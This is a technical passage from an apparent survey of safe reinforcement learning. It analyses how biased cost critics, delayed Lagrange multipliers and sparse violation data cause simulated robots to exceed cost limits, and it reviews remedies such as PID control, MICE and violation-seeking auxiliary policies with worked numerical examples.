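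CPO has sources of error besides the critic. The prediction uses the states of the old policy, so even exact advantages allow some violation, for which Achiam and colleagues derive a worst-case bound. CPO also replaces the constraint with a linear approximation and the divergence with a quadratic one. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists three resulting problems: sampling error, approximation error, and the need to invert a matrix with as many rows as the policy network has parameters. CPO inverts this matrix only approximately. A line search then shortens the step until the constraints hold on the sampled data. If no step in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraints, CPO takes a recovery step meant only to lower cost. Since the critic helps to estimate which direction lowers cost, a bad critic can misdirect this step too.

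In their own tests, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. When a simulated four-legged "ant" was trained to run in circles, the baseline roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler point robots safe but could greatly reduce their reward.

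CPO succeeded in these tests partly because of a safety margin. In most of them, Achiam and colleagues increased each step's cost by a learned probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which they found almost completely offset the approximation errors. Without such a margin, CPO often finishes over the cost limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

Later trust-region methods still depend on the cost advantage. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. With exact calculations and a safe starting policy, this would rule out violations. But the exact region depends on the cost of a policy that the agent has not yet run, so the practical version uses an estimate built from sampled cost advantages.

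*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CPO's predicted cost but starts to penalise it before it reaches the limit. If g is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty acts like a multiplier of −1/(τg) while g is safely negative, and of τ once the policy reaches or passes the limit. With τ = 10 and a limit of 25, the multiplier is about 0.03 at a predicted cost of 22 and 10 at a predicted cost of 28. The early penalty helps if the estimate is roughly right. But if the estimate is 6 too low, a policy with a true cost of 28 still gets a multiplier of about 0.03, so the penalty comes too late.

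### Screening sampled actions

The critic can also intervene at the moment of action. In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, where the critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, the agent samples an action from its policy and runs it only if

Q̂_C(s, a) ≤ ε  with  ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

Here χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. If the action fails the test, the agent samples another. In practice, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest prediction among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none passes.

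The threshold ε can be very small. If χ is 0.1, the measured failure rate is 0.06 and γ is 0.99, then ε is 0.0004, and a prediction error of 0.01 is 25 times as large. If the measured rate exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative, and no valid probability can fall below it. The agent then always takes the action with the lowest predicted probability, so its safety depends on how well the critic ranks the sampled actions.

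Averaging gives no protection here, because underestimating the cost of a single action is enough to cause a failure. Sampling actions until one passes the critic's test makes this worse when the policy mostly proposes unsafe actions. Suppose that only 1% of the actions proposed in some state are safe, and that the critic passes all of these and correctly rejects 98% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 safe actions and 198 unsafe ones pass, so the first action to pass is unsafe about two times in three. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost has a similar weakness, because it tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

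Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their critic to overestimate the probability of failure. They also use it in a CPO-style constraint with a multiplier, so the policy itself should learn to propose fewer unsafe actions. The two layers are not independent, though, because a hazard that the critic misses can pass through both. (The same kind of screen can run as a safety filter after training, when the agent may meet unfamiliar states.)

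Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, let the agent act freely but change the reward it receives. They add the cost incurred so far in the episode to the critic's prediction of the cost to come, and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on this total. The weight is close to 1 well below the limit, 0 at the limit and sharply negative above it. In their example the limit is 25 and the weight is roughly 1 − 3^(total − 25). If a robot has spent 15 steps in hazards, at a cost of 1 per step, and will spend 13 more, the correct total is 28 and the reward should be multiplied by −26. If the critic predicts only 7 more, the estimated total is 22 and the reward is multiplied by 0.96 instead. Their critic's training loss also penalises large predictions to prevent overestimation, which makes underestimates like this one more likely.

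### Overshoot, oscillation and PID control

A Lagrangian method can violate the limit even with a perfect critic, because the multiplier reacts late. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost is 35, and the multiplier λ starts at 0 but must be 1 to keep the policy within budget. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.5 per update and reaches 1 after two updates. The policy takes longer to adapt, so the cost is still above the limit and λ keeps rising, perhaps to 2, twice the value needed. λ can't fall until the cost drops below the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ slowly declines, and the cost rises above the limit again.

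Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and poorly tuned integral control makes the controlled quantity swing, with the control signal a quarter of a cycle behind. They observed overshoot or slow oscillation in most Safety Gym environments. Their remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

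λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D are adjustable gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the integral part contributes 1.0 and K_P is 0.1. At a cost of 35, the multiplier λ is 2.0. When the cost falls to 25, λ drops to 1.0 at once, and at 20 it is 0.5. The derivative part raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. With K_D = 0.1, an increase from 15 to 22 adds 0.7. Mathematically, the policy and multiplier behave like a mass on a spring, and the proportional part adds friction.

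On a difficult button task for the four-legged robot, proportional control damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising the integral gain K_I also reduced them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. A multiplier that changes very slowly, as convergence proofs often assume, can leave the limit violated for many updates. Baelde found that the default multiplier step sizes in the three codebases are 117 or 167 times the policy's, far from the conditions the proofs cover.

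Later evidence on PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training even after considerable tuning. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared a range of methods on Safety-Gymnasium over five training runs each. Each cell below gives the final reward and then the cost, against a limit of 25:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
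|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car, button | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| Point, goal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Point, button | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |

PID control earned little reward on these navigation tasks but was competitive on several speed-limited running tasks. One possible reason is the choice of gains. Stooke and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and note that multiplying all rewards by 10 requires gains 10 times as large, unless the method rescales the two gradients.

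CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues' own method, adds an immediate correction to λ whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction grows with the violation and shrinks where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. CSPO gave the best results in the table. However, it has to estimate that effect from the cost advantages, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that the estimate may be noisy when costs are sparse.

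Other work from 2026 also focuses on the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the sudden jump in the best multiplier at the limit, and its method met the average cost budget in all six test settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with PID as a special case, and reports less oscillation. Some methods that aim for safety at every step use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, this makes oscillation worse, because the network can penalise safe states near a hazard and, as the policy changes, lose the penalties for dangerous ones.

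A better controller does not correct a biased cost estimate. If the cost limit d is 25 and the true cost is 28, an estimate of 22 makes the proportional term of a PID controller lower the penalty immediately. The integral term still settles only when the estimate reaches 25. The augmented Lagrangian that Wu and colleagues use for damping has the same limitation. It replaces λ in the policy update with max(0, λ + κ(Ĵ_C − d)), where κ is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the estimate of 22 gives a weight of 0.7, whereas the true cost would give 1.3.

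### Telling optimiser errors from critic errors

A training log that records the measured cost, the critic's estimate on the same scale and the multiplier can often show which part is at fault:

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings above and below the limit, and λ peaks as the cost returns to it | Delay in the multiplier | PID control or another step size |
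| Cost stays above the limit while λ falls or remains at zero | An underestimate drives the multiplier | Measured cost in the multiplier update |
| Cost stays above the limit while λ keeps rising | The critic misses the source of the cost, or no policy can meet the limit | A comparison of predicted and measured cost by location |
| Cost exceeds the limit after most CPO updates by a similar amount | Error in the predicted change | A smaller trust region or a safety margin |

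The causes can occur together. Wide swings in the multiplier change the policy quickly and leave the critic out of date, and a critic that is slow to predict the cost of a hazard can cause an overshoot. Gao and colleagues found underestimated costs in both CPO and PID Lagrangian training, so neither method guarantees an accurate critic.

In simulation, a direct test of whether the critic causes violations is to keep the optimiser unchanged and replace the critic's values with average costs over many fresh episodes from the same states and actions. The critic caused any violations that disappear, and the rest come from the optimiser or from a limit that the policy cannot meet.

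## Why minimising a noisy estimate makes cost look too low

Even when a critic's errors average zero, the cost looks too low whenever the policy prefers actions with low estimates, because some of those estimates are low only due to error. The same effect makes reward look too high in ordinary reinforcement learning, where researchers have studied it since 1993.

### The expected minimum

Suppose that the critic's estimate for each action in some state is Q̂_C(a) = Q_C(a) + ε_a, where the noise ε_a averages zero. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The smallest of the estimates can't be larger than the estimate for a*, and on average the estimate for a* is correct. Therefore

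E[ min_a Q̂_C(a) ] ≤ min_a Q_C(a)

The two sides are equal only if a* always has the smallest estimate.

Suppose four actions all have a true cost of 2.0, and the critic predicts 2.09, 1.88, 2.04 and 1.99. The predictions average 2.0, but the smallest is 1.88. If the noise is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest prediction is too low by an average of 0.056 with two actions, 0.103 with four and 0.25 with a hundred.

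Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the equivalent result for reward in Q-learning, whose training target uses the highest estimate in the next state. If n actions are equally good and the noise is uniform between −e and e, the highest estimate is too high by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With four actions and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, e is 0.173 and the average error is 0.104, so the shape of the noise hardly matters here.

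The bias is largest when all actions have the same true future cost. It disappears if the best action's range of possible estimates doesn't overlap with any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation to be close to the worst case, because many movements lead to places of about equal value, and games to be further from it, because few moves are good. On an open stretch of floor, the wheeled robot's actions are nearly equal in future cost, so the bias in its critic can be close to its maximum.

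Minimising can make cost look too low even when the errors aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. The same bound applies to how far the lowest cost estimate is below the true cost, so with four actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, that estimate is at least 0.058 too low.

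### How bootstrapping accumulates the bias

A loss of 0.103 is equivalent to about one unsafe step per episode, which would be tolerable if it occurred once. But bootstrapping passes the loss on from state to state. If every target takes the minimum over four equally costly actions with fresh noise, the average underestimate B grows with each backup (each application of the training target) as

B ← 0.99 × (B + 0.103)

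and settles at 0.99 × 0.103 / 0.01, about 10.2. Starting from an unbiased critic, B is about 1.0 after 10 backups, 2.5 after 28 and 6.5 after 100. The robot's limit on the discounted scale is 2.5, so 28 backups are enough to hide a cost equal to the whole budget. If the true cost is 15, the critic settles at about 5.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) gives a more general account of how errors accumulate. Each update leaves a small mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the error in the final estimate is the discounted sum of the mismatches over all the steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, a constant mismatch produces an error 100 times as large.

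Errors of this size have occurred in practice. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal around an obstacle. One type of network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although the maximum reward was 1. With their best method, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98.

The figure of 10.2 depends on several simplifications:

- **Equal actions.** With two actions, the loss per backup falls from 0.056 to below 0.001 if one of them costs 0.3 more than the other.
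- **Independent errors.** A network that underestimates one action usually underestimates similar actions too. If the errors of the four actions have a correlation of 0.9, the loss per backup is 0.033 and the total is 3.2.
- **Fresh noise that never shrinks.** A lookup table can average noise away over time. For a simple problem with k actions and n episodes, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the bias in Q-learning is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. At that rate, four times as much data halves the bias. A neural network can keep errors in rarely visited states for much longer.
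- **An exact minimum.** Most safe reinforcement learning methods use the next action that the policy chooses, which may not have the lowest estimate.

*Averaged-DQN* (2016) reduces variance by averaging the estimates from successive copies of the network. Its experiments give some support to the hypothesis that variance is the main cause of overestimated reward in deep Q-learning.

### From an explicit minimum to a trained policy

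SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, has no minimum over actions in its cost target. Minimisation still happens through the policy, because training has already shifted it towards actions with low cost estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that training a policy on reward estimates is enough to bias them under certain conditions, and Gao and colleagues extended the argument to cost.

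Compare two small updates of the same policy. One uses the critic and produces π̂, and the other uses the true costs and produces π_true. Averaged over states,

Q̂_C(π̂) ≤ Q̂_C(π_true) ≤ Q_C(π_true) ≤ Q_C(π̂)

The first inequality holds because the update that produced π̂ lowers the estimated cost as fast as possible. The last holds because the update that produced π_true does the same for the true cost. Together they show that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy the agent will follow.

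The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of π_true, and it can fail if the critic's estimates start too high. The argument also treats the update as if its only objective were to lower cost. A Lagrangian update lowers −Q̂_R + λQ̂_C, so the first and last inequalities apply to this combination and may not hold for cost alone.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) gives a similar account for reward, where policy updates selectively exploit small errors in the critic. The paper's upper bound on the bias is proportional to the variance of the estimates divided by a temperature, which is higher when the policy exploits the critic less completely. By the same reasoning, the bias in cost should be smaller when the policy changes slowly and keeps some randomness.

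### Selection by the budget

A policy that never minimises cost can still select underestimated costs if it compares estimates with a budget. Suppose 100 actions all have a true cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the critic's noise has a standard deviation of 5. An estimate falls within the budget only if it is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens with probability 0.159. About 16 actions therefore look safe, although they all exceed the budget. Their estimates average 22.4 rather than 30, even though the critic is unbiased across all 100 actions.

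A safety margin reduces the number of mistakes but may not prevent them all. If the agent accepts only actions with an estimated cost of 20 or less, about 2 of the 100 actions still pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 90%.

Now suppose that 50 of the actions cost 20 instead, which makes them safe. About 42 of these pass the original test, as do about 8 of the 50 unsafe ones. An agent that chose at random among the accepted actions would choose an unsafe one 16% of the time. If the unsafe actions bring more reward, as a shortcut through a hazard does, an agent that maximises reward will choose one of the 8.

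Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to disappoint because its estimate is probably too favourable. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes one instance of the curse, in which a strategy is chosen by comparing its estimated mean cost with a budget.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect in engineering design, outside reinforcement learning. They trained models to predict whether a design meets a constraint, such as minimum pressure in a water network, and had an optimiser find the cheapest design the model accepted. They then added a safety margin that covered the model's error on about 90% of random inputs. In the worst case, the margin covered the error on only 17%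 of the designs the optimiser returned. They also proved that a margin can cover the error on any chosen share of random inputs while the probability that the returned design is infeasible takes any value from 0 to 1. A cost critic that is accurate on random samples from the replay buffer can likewise be wrong about the actions the policy prefers.

### When the bias should weaken or reverse

The multiplier λ determines how strongly a Lagrangian policy selects on cost. Suppose four actions are equal in both true reward and true cost, and both critics have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy picks the action with the highest Q̂_R − λQ̂_C. On average, the error in the chosen action's cost estimate is then −0.103λ/√(1 + λ²):

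| λ | Error per backup | Accumulated error at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.010 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −0.073 | −7.2 |
| 10 | −0.102 | −10.1 |

When λ = 0, the cost critic doesn't affect the policy update, so its underestimates can't push the policy towards particular actions. The same is true in CPO when the policy is so far within budget that the constraint doesn't affect the update.

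If the multiplier λ is updated from the critic's estimates, an underestimate lowers λ, which weakens the selection that produced the underestimate. The policy may still violate the limit, but now because it is maximising reward with little penalty on cost. If λ is updated from measured cost instead, violations raise λ, and the policy more strongly favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

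The bias can also reverse. If the two critics make similar errors, perhaps because they learn from the same data, actions with overestimated reward tend to have overestimated cost too. With a correlation of 0.5 and λ = 0, the chosen action's estimated cost is on average 0.05 too high, which accumulates to about 5. A floor of zero on the cost critic's output has a similar but smaller effect in safe states. If the true cost of all four actions is zero, the floor removes the negative errors, so the smallest estimate is on average slightly too high.

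New experience can also reduce the bias. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimated rewards spread through bootstrapping more than underestimated ones, because the policy favours actions that look rewarding. For cost, underestimates spread more. But an agent that keeps collecting data tries the underestimated actions, incurs their real cost and can correct the critic. It avoids the overestimated actions, so those errors may persist. Underestimation may therefore be partly temporary, but the agent has to violate the constraint to correct it.

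### Measured underestimation

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag on PointButton2, where a point robot has to press buttons while avoiding obstacles, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each measurement during training used 100 episodes of the current policy.

They found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction on both tasks, but show the gap only as curves. The scale runs from −10 to 0 for PointButton2 and from −40 to 40 for Hopper, so a reader can tell little more than the order of magnitude. With costs of 0 or 1, a gap of −10 would make a steady rate of one unsafe step in ten look like zero. The cost in Hopper is the robot's speed, so the two gaps are not comparable.

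Gao and colleagues found that CPO and PID Lagrangian consistently underestimated cost across several environments. They used 1,000 episodes for each check, and they too show the gaps only as curves.

The finding for CPO and PID Lagrangian is harder to explain by minimisation alone. Both methods are on-policy, and their critics learn V_C from the costs of episodes that the current policy has just produced, with no minimum over actions in the target. Selection can still contribute, because each update favours actions that happened to have low estimated costs in the latest batch. But other causes would produce the same curves. A new network usually predicts values near zero, so it underestimates substantial costs until training corrects it. A critic that lags behind its policy also underestimates cost while the policy is becoming more dangerous, for instance when a robot first learns to move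 fast.

Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that cost signals are sparse. They tracked the bias of several off-policy methods on five navigation tasks, with ten training runs per method. Cost estimates were too low early in training, when violations also occurred. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than exploration, was the main obstacle on these tasks. Later in training, the baselines were either too cautious or unstable, while the bias of the method Li and colleagues proposed approached zero. Several baselines already had features intended to raise the cost estimate, so the early underestimation is unlikely to come only from minimising a noisy estimate.

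Wu and colleagues noticed something similar with their remedy, which adds a margin to the cost estimate to account for disagreement among several critics. The adjusted estimate was too high from the start on Hopper, as intended, but it was not too high early on in PointButton2. They too attribute this to sparse costs.

### MICE

Gao and colleagues' remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation, or MICE. It adds an artificial cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, and adjusts the size of this cost according to the critic's measured error. It works in five steps:

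1. **Store unsafe states.** After each round of data collection, MICE stores the states in which the agent incurred a cost. A fixed random projection compresses each state to fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances between states. The memory holds states from the latest policy, so that it covers hazards the agent is likely to meet again.

2. **Measure similarity.** For a new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest states in memory. A stored state at distance l has a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 1 for an identical state, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.001 at a distance of 1.

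3. **Calculate the added cost.** The added cost c_I is the square root of the sum of the 10 similarities. If all 10 neighbours are identical to the new state, c_I is 3.16. If they are all at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. MICE then normalises these values to keep training stable.

4. **Train the critic on both costs.** The target becomes c + βc_I + γQ̂_C(s′, a′), where β is the correction factor. The critic now predicts a higher cost near known hazards and, through bootstrapping, in the states that lead to them.

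5. **Adjust the correction factor.** MICE compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost measured along recent trajectories. If the difference is e, the new factor is

β ← max( 0, γ^n (β − αe/c_I) )

where α is the critic's step size and n is the number of updates so far. An underestimate makes e negative and raises the term in brackets, while an overestimate lowers it.

Suppose β = 1, α = 0.1, c_I = 1 and the critic is 2 too low. The term in brackets is then 1.2. After 10 updates, γ^n is 0.90 and the new factor is 1.09. The factor falls to 0.44 after 100 updates and 0.008 after 500, so the added cost fades even if the critic is still too low. Gao and colleagues include γ^n so that the critic converges to the correct values. They prove this convergence for a finite problem with a lookup table and unlimited visits to every state and action. However, γ^n also makes the protection weakest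 late in training, when a neural network may still have errors.

MICE has two versions, one built on CPO and the other on PID Lagrangian. Both also include βc_I in the cost advantage they use to update the policy.

### Results and ablations

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits. They trained each method six times, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. The baselines included PID Lagrangian and two methods that aim for no violations, Saute and Simmer.

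MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, as Saute and Simmer did, but earned more reward than they did. In further tests, it also had lower costs than CPO on two button tasks with about the same reward. The critic's estimates were clearly higher than those of the baselines, and their difference from the measured cost approached zero. (The constraint is defined on discounted cost, so if the limit of 25 was not converted from an episode count, it is far looser than it appears.)

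A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, adapting the pair of reward critics that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced. On the point and car goal tasks, this reduced the underestimation in PID Lagrangian but did not eliminate it. MICE's estimates were closer to the true cost, and it had fewer violations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two critics' errors remained correlated, in which case the higher estimate can still be too low.

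An ablation in the MICE paper replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The paper concludes that MICE does more than make the agent cautious, because adding a larger amount to the estimate does not guarantee fewer violations.

The result suggests that it matters where the extra cost is added. But a constant is a weak comparison, because no policy can avoid it. In the CPO version, it doesn't change the expected direction of the policy update, since it doesn't favour any action over another. In the PID version, adding 3 at every step would add 300 to the discounted cost at γ = 0.99 and β = 1, so every policy would appear far over budget. Neither case shows what a sensible fixed penalty near hazards would achieve.

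### Whether the bias causes the violations

The experiments show that underestimation and violations occur together and that MICE reduces both. They don't isolate the bias as the cause, because MICE also changes what the policy has to achieve. Its stated constraint can be rewritten as

J_C(π_k) + predicted change in real cost ≤ d − I

where I is the expected discounted sum of the added costs βc_I. If the limit on the discounted scale is 2.5 and the added cost averages 0.005 per step, I is 0.5 and the policy has to meet a limit of 2.0. This is equivalent to lowering the budget from 25 unsafe steps to 20, and it would reduce violations even if the critic had been exact.

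The two versions of MICE apply this constraint differently. The PID version includes the added cost in the signal that drives the multiplier, so the multiplier rises before the real cost reaches the limit. The CPO version compares the measured cost with the full budget and uses the added cost only to estimate which policy updates reduce cost. This doesn't lower the budget directly, but it still steers the policy away from areas near known hazards.

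The measured gap also doesn't fully explain violations in CPO. CPO measures its current cost from fresh episodes, and a constant error cancels in the cost advantage, so the critic causes violations only if it underestimates the cost of dangerous actions more than that of safe ones. Gao and colleagues plot the gap against training time, which doesn't show whether it did. In methods that use the critic to update the multiplier, a uniform underestimate is enough to cause violations.

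The comparison with two critics is the best evidence that the size of the bias matters. Plain PID Lagrangian underestimated cost the most, two critics underestimated it less, and MICE underestimated it the least and had the fewest violations. But taking the higher of two estimates makes the critic more accurate and also makes the policy more cautious, and either effect could explain the ordering. The same ambiguity applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that violations rose significantly when they removed the margin from their ensemble.

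Two further experiments could separate the explanations. The first would run ordinary CPO or PID Lagrangian with the budget lowered by I, which reproduces the stricter limit without correcting the critic. Gao and colleagues ran MICE with limits of 0, 15 and 25, so a matching run of CPO with a limit of 15 would have been a simple start. The second would run MICE with its memory but hold β fixed, so that the agent still avoids known hazards but the critic's measured error is not corrected. If violations fell just as much in these runs, MICE's benefit would come mainly from caution, and correcting the bias would matter less than its results suggest.

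## Too few violations to learn from

A cost critic learns about danger from unsafe steps, and a policy that is becoming safer supplies fewer and fewer of them. Suppose the robot runs 1,000 episodes and each one ends in failure with probability p. The observed share of failures estimates p with a relative standard error of

√( (1 − p) / (1,000 p) )

If we estimate a policy's failure probability p from 1,000 independent episodes, the relative standard error is about 9% when p = 0.1 and about 100% when p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, which makes the estimate zero, and reducing the error to 9% would take about 111,000 episodes. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that fails three times per 1,000 episodes on average still has a 5% chance of such a run.

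The absolute error, however, shrinks from 0.0095 at p = 0.1 to 0.001 at p = 0.001. Scarcity therefore matters most when the limit is close to zero. The wheeled robot, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, is unlikely to run short of examples, because a training batch of 256 steps contains about six unsafe ones at the limit. If only one step in 1,000 is unsafe, 77% of such batches contain none.

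### The safety paradox

Yang and colleagues, who proposed feasible dual policy iteration, call this problem the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations for the critic to learn from, so the critic becomes less accurate and the policy then becomes less safe. Sparse rewards don't cause the same problem, because an agent that gets better at earning reward sees more of it.

Here, the constraint h(x) ≤ 0 must hold at every step. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which it has no chance of violating the constraint. A feasibility function is any function that is zero or negative in exactly that region. The main example is the constraint decay function F(x) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps to the first violation.

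The first theorem concerns an estimate F̂ made by running K independent episodes from x and averaging γ^N. If x is infeasible and N has a finite mean μ and variance σ², then

E[ |F̂ − F| / F ] ≤ |ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ

The right-hand side grows with both μ and σ. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ increases. The second theorem shows that σ does not decrease. It uses a function D that measures the distance to a violation, and calls one policy safer than another in a state if it is less likely to reduce D at the next step. The variance of N is then at least as large for the safer policy, provided that:

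- D changes by no more than a fixed amount per step.
- The state is far from a violation, and the time needed to cover the first stretch of that distance is only weakly correlated with the time needed for the rest.
- Both policies can reach a violation from the state, and at each step both are at least as likely to approach it as not.

The last condition excludes the policies that safe reinforcement learning is trying to produce, which mostly steer away from danger. If a policy never reaches a violation from x, neither theorem applies, and its own episodes give the correct value, zero, every time. (The critic can still be wrong about actions that such a policy does not take.)

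The theorems also show only that an upper bound on the error grows; the error itself may not. Yang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a random walk, for which the bound and the actual error can be compared. Suppose a hazard lies 10 steps to the robot's right, and the robot moves right with probability p and left otherwise. The table uses K = 100 and γ = 0.97, the cost discount in their experiments, and gives the actual errors as root-mean-square values.

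| p | Mean steps to violation | True F | Bound on relative error | Actual relative error | Actual absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| 0.52 | 250 | 0.12 | 290,000 | 0.14 | 0.017 |

(These figures add up the variances of the 10 independent stages. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the variance of one stage by 10² instead of 10.)

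As the walk becomes safer, the relative error grows by a factor of about 18, while the bound grows by a factor of about 16 million. F̂ and F both lie between 0 and 1, so the relative error can't exceed 1/F. In the second row 1/F is 3.3, so a bound of 5.2 is useless. The bound is loose partly because its second term doesn't contain K, so running more episodes never reduces that term. The absolute error stops growing between the second and third rows. This matters in practice because the algorithm of Yang and colleagues compares F̂ with a fixed threshold of 0.1, so the absolute error determines whether a state ends up on the wrong side.

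The theorems cover whole-episode estimates, but most critics bootstrap. Yang and colleagues sketch an argument, but not a proof, that the larger variance carries over into bootstrapped targets. They give a similar sketch for the ordinary cost value function, cutting each episode at its violations so that the total cost becomes a discounted sum of terms like F.

### A second policy that seeks violations

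Feasible dual policy iteration adds a second policy, trained to violate the constraint as soon as possible. A limit on the KL divergence in both directions keeps it close to the main policy. Whenever the critic classifies more than 95% of recent steps as feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the total amount of data stays the same.

The critic is supposed to describe the main policy, so Yang and colleagues correct the data from the second policy with importance weighting. For each action so far in the episode, they divide the main policy's probability of taking it by the second policy's, then multiply these ratios to get the current step's weight. If every ratio is 0.5, a step that comes after 10 actions has a weight of about 0.001 and hardly affects the critic. The divergence limit is meant to keep the weights from vanishing, but at the chosen setting of 5 it still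 allows a typical ratio of e⁻⁵, about 0.007, per action. Unsafe steps in the buffer may therefore affect the critic much less than their share of the data suggests.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, eight in navigation and six with speed limits. They set the cost limit to zero and did five training runs per task, each lasting 2 million steps. Towards the end of training without the second policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly all tasks. The share was about ten times higher in most tasks with the second policy. On four navigation tasks, they also compared the critic's predictions with real outcomes for 100,000 states. The errors were clustered more tightly around zero with the second policy than without it.

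On the point robot's goal task, the second policy reduced the final number of unsafe steps per episode from 0.61 to 0.09, while the reward fell only from 26.5 to 25.8. On the push task, unsafe steps fell from 0.78 to 0.44 per episode, but the standard deviation between runs was over 0.5 for both versions. On the speed task for the two-legged "half-cheetah", both versions finished with no violations, so the cycle doesn't always occur.

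These results fit the paradox, but the second policy also gives the critic more varied states, which could improve its predictions even if the share of violations stayed the same. A useful control would be a second policy that explores at random near the main one without seeking violations. More unsafe data can also make results worse. In tests on eight tasks, letting the second policy start once 50% of recent steps looked feasible raised the average cost from 0.3% to 2.0% of an unconstrained agent's. Raising the divergence limit from 5 to 10 increased it to 6.0% and eliminated nearly all the reward on the car's push task.

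The method is meant for simulators. On a physical robot, the second policy would steer the robot into hazards for up to half of the data collection. For robots that must learn in the real world, Yang and colleagues point to methods that allow violations only in a model of the environment.

### Old failures in the replay buffer

An off-policy learner can face the paradox even when its replay buffer keeps every failure from early training. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the buffer could hold 2 million steps, the length of a whole training run, so no violation had to be discarded. The share of violations in the buffer still fell below 1%.

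A smaller replay buffer loses more of the unsafe steps from early training. Suppose 10% of steps are unsafe for the first 100,000 steps and 0.1% after that. At 2 million steps, a buffer that keeps everything contains 11,900 unsafe steps, or 0.6% of its data. A buffer that keeps only the latest 500,000 steps contains 500 unsafe ones, or 0.1%.

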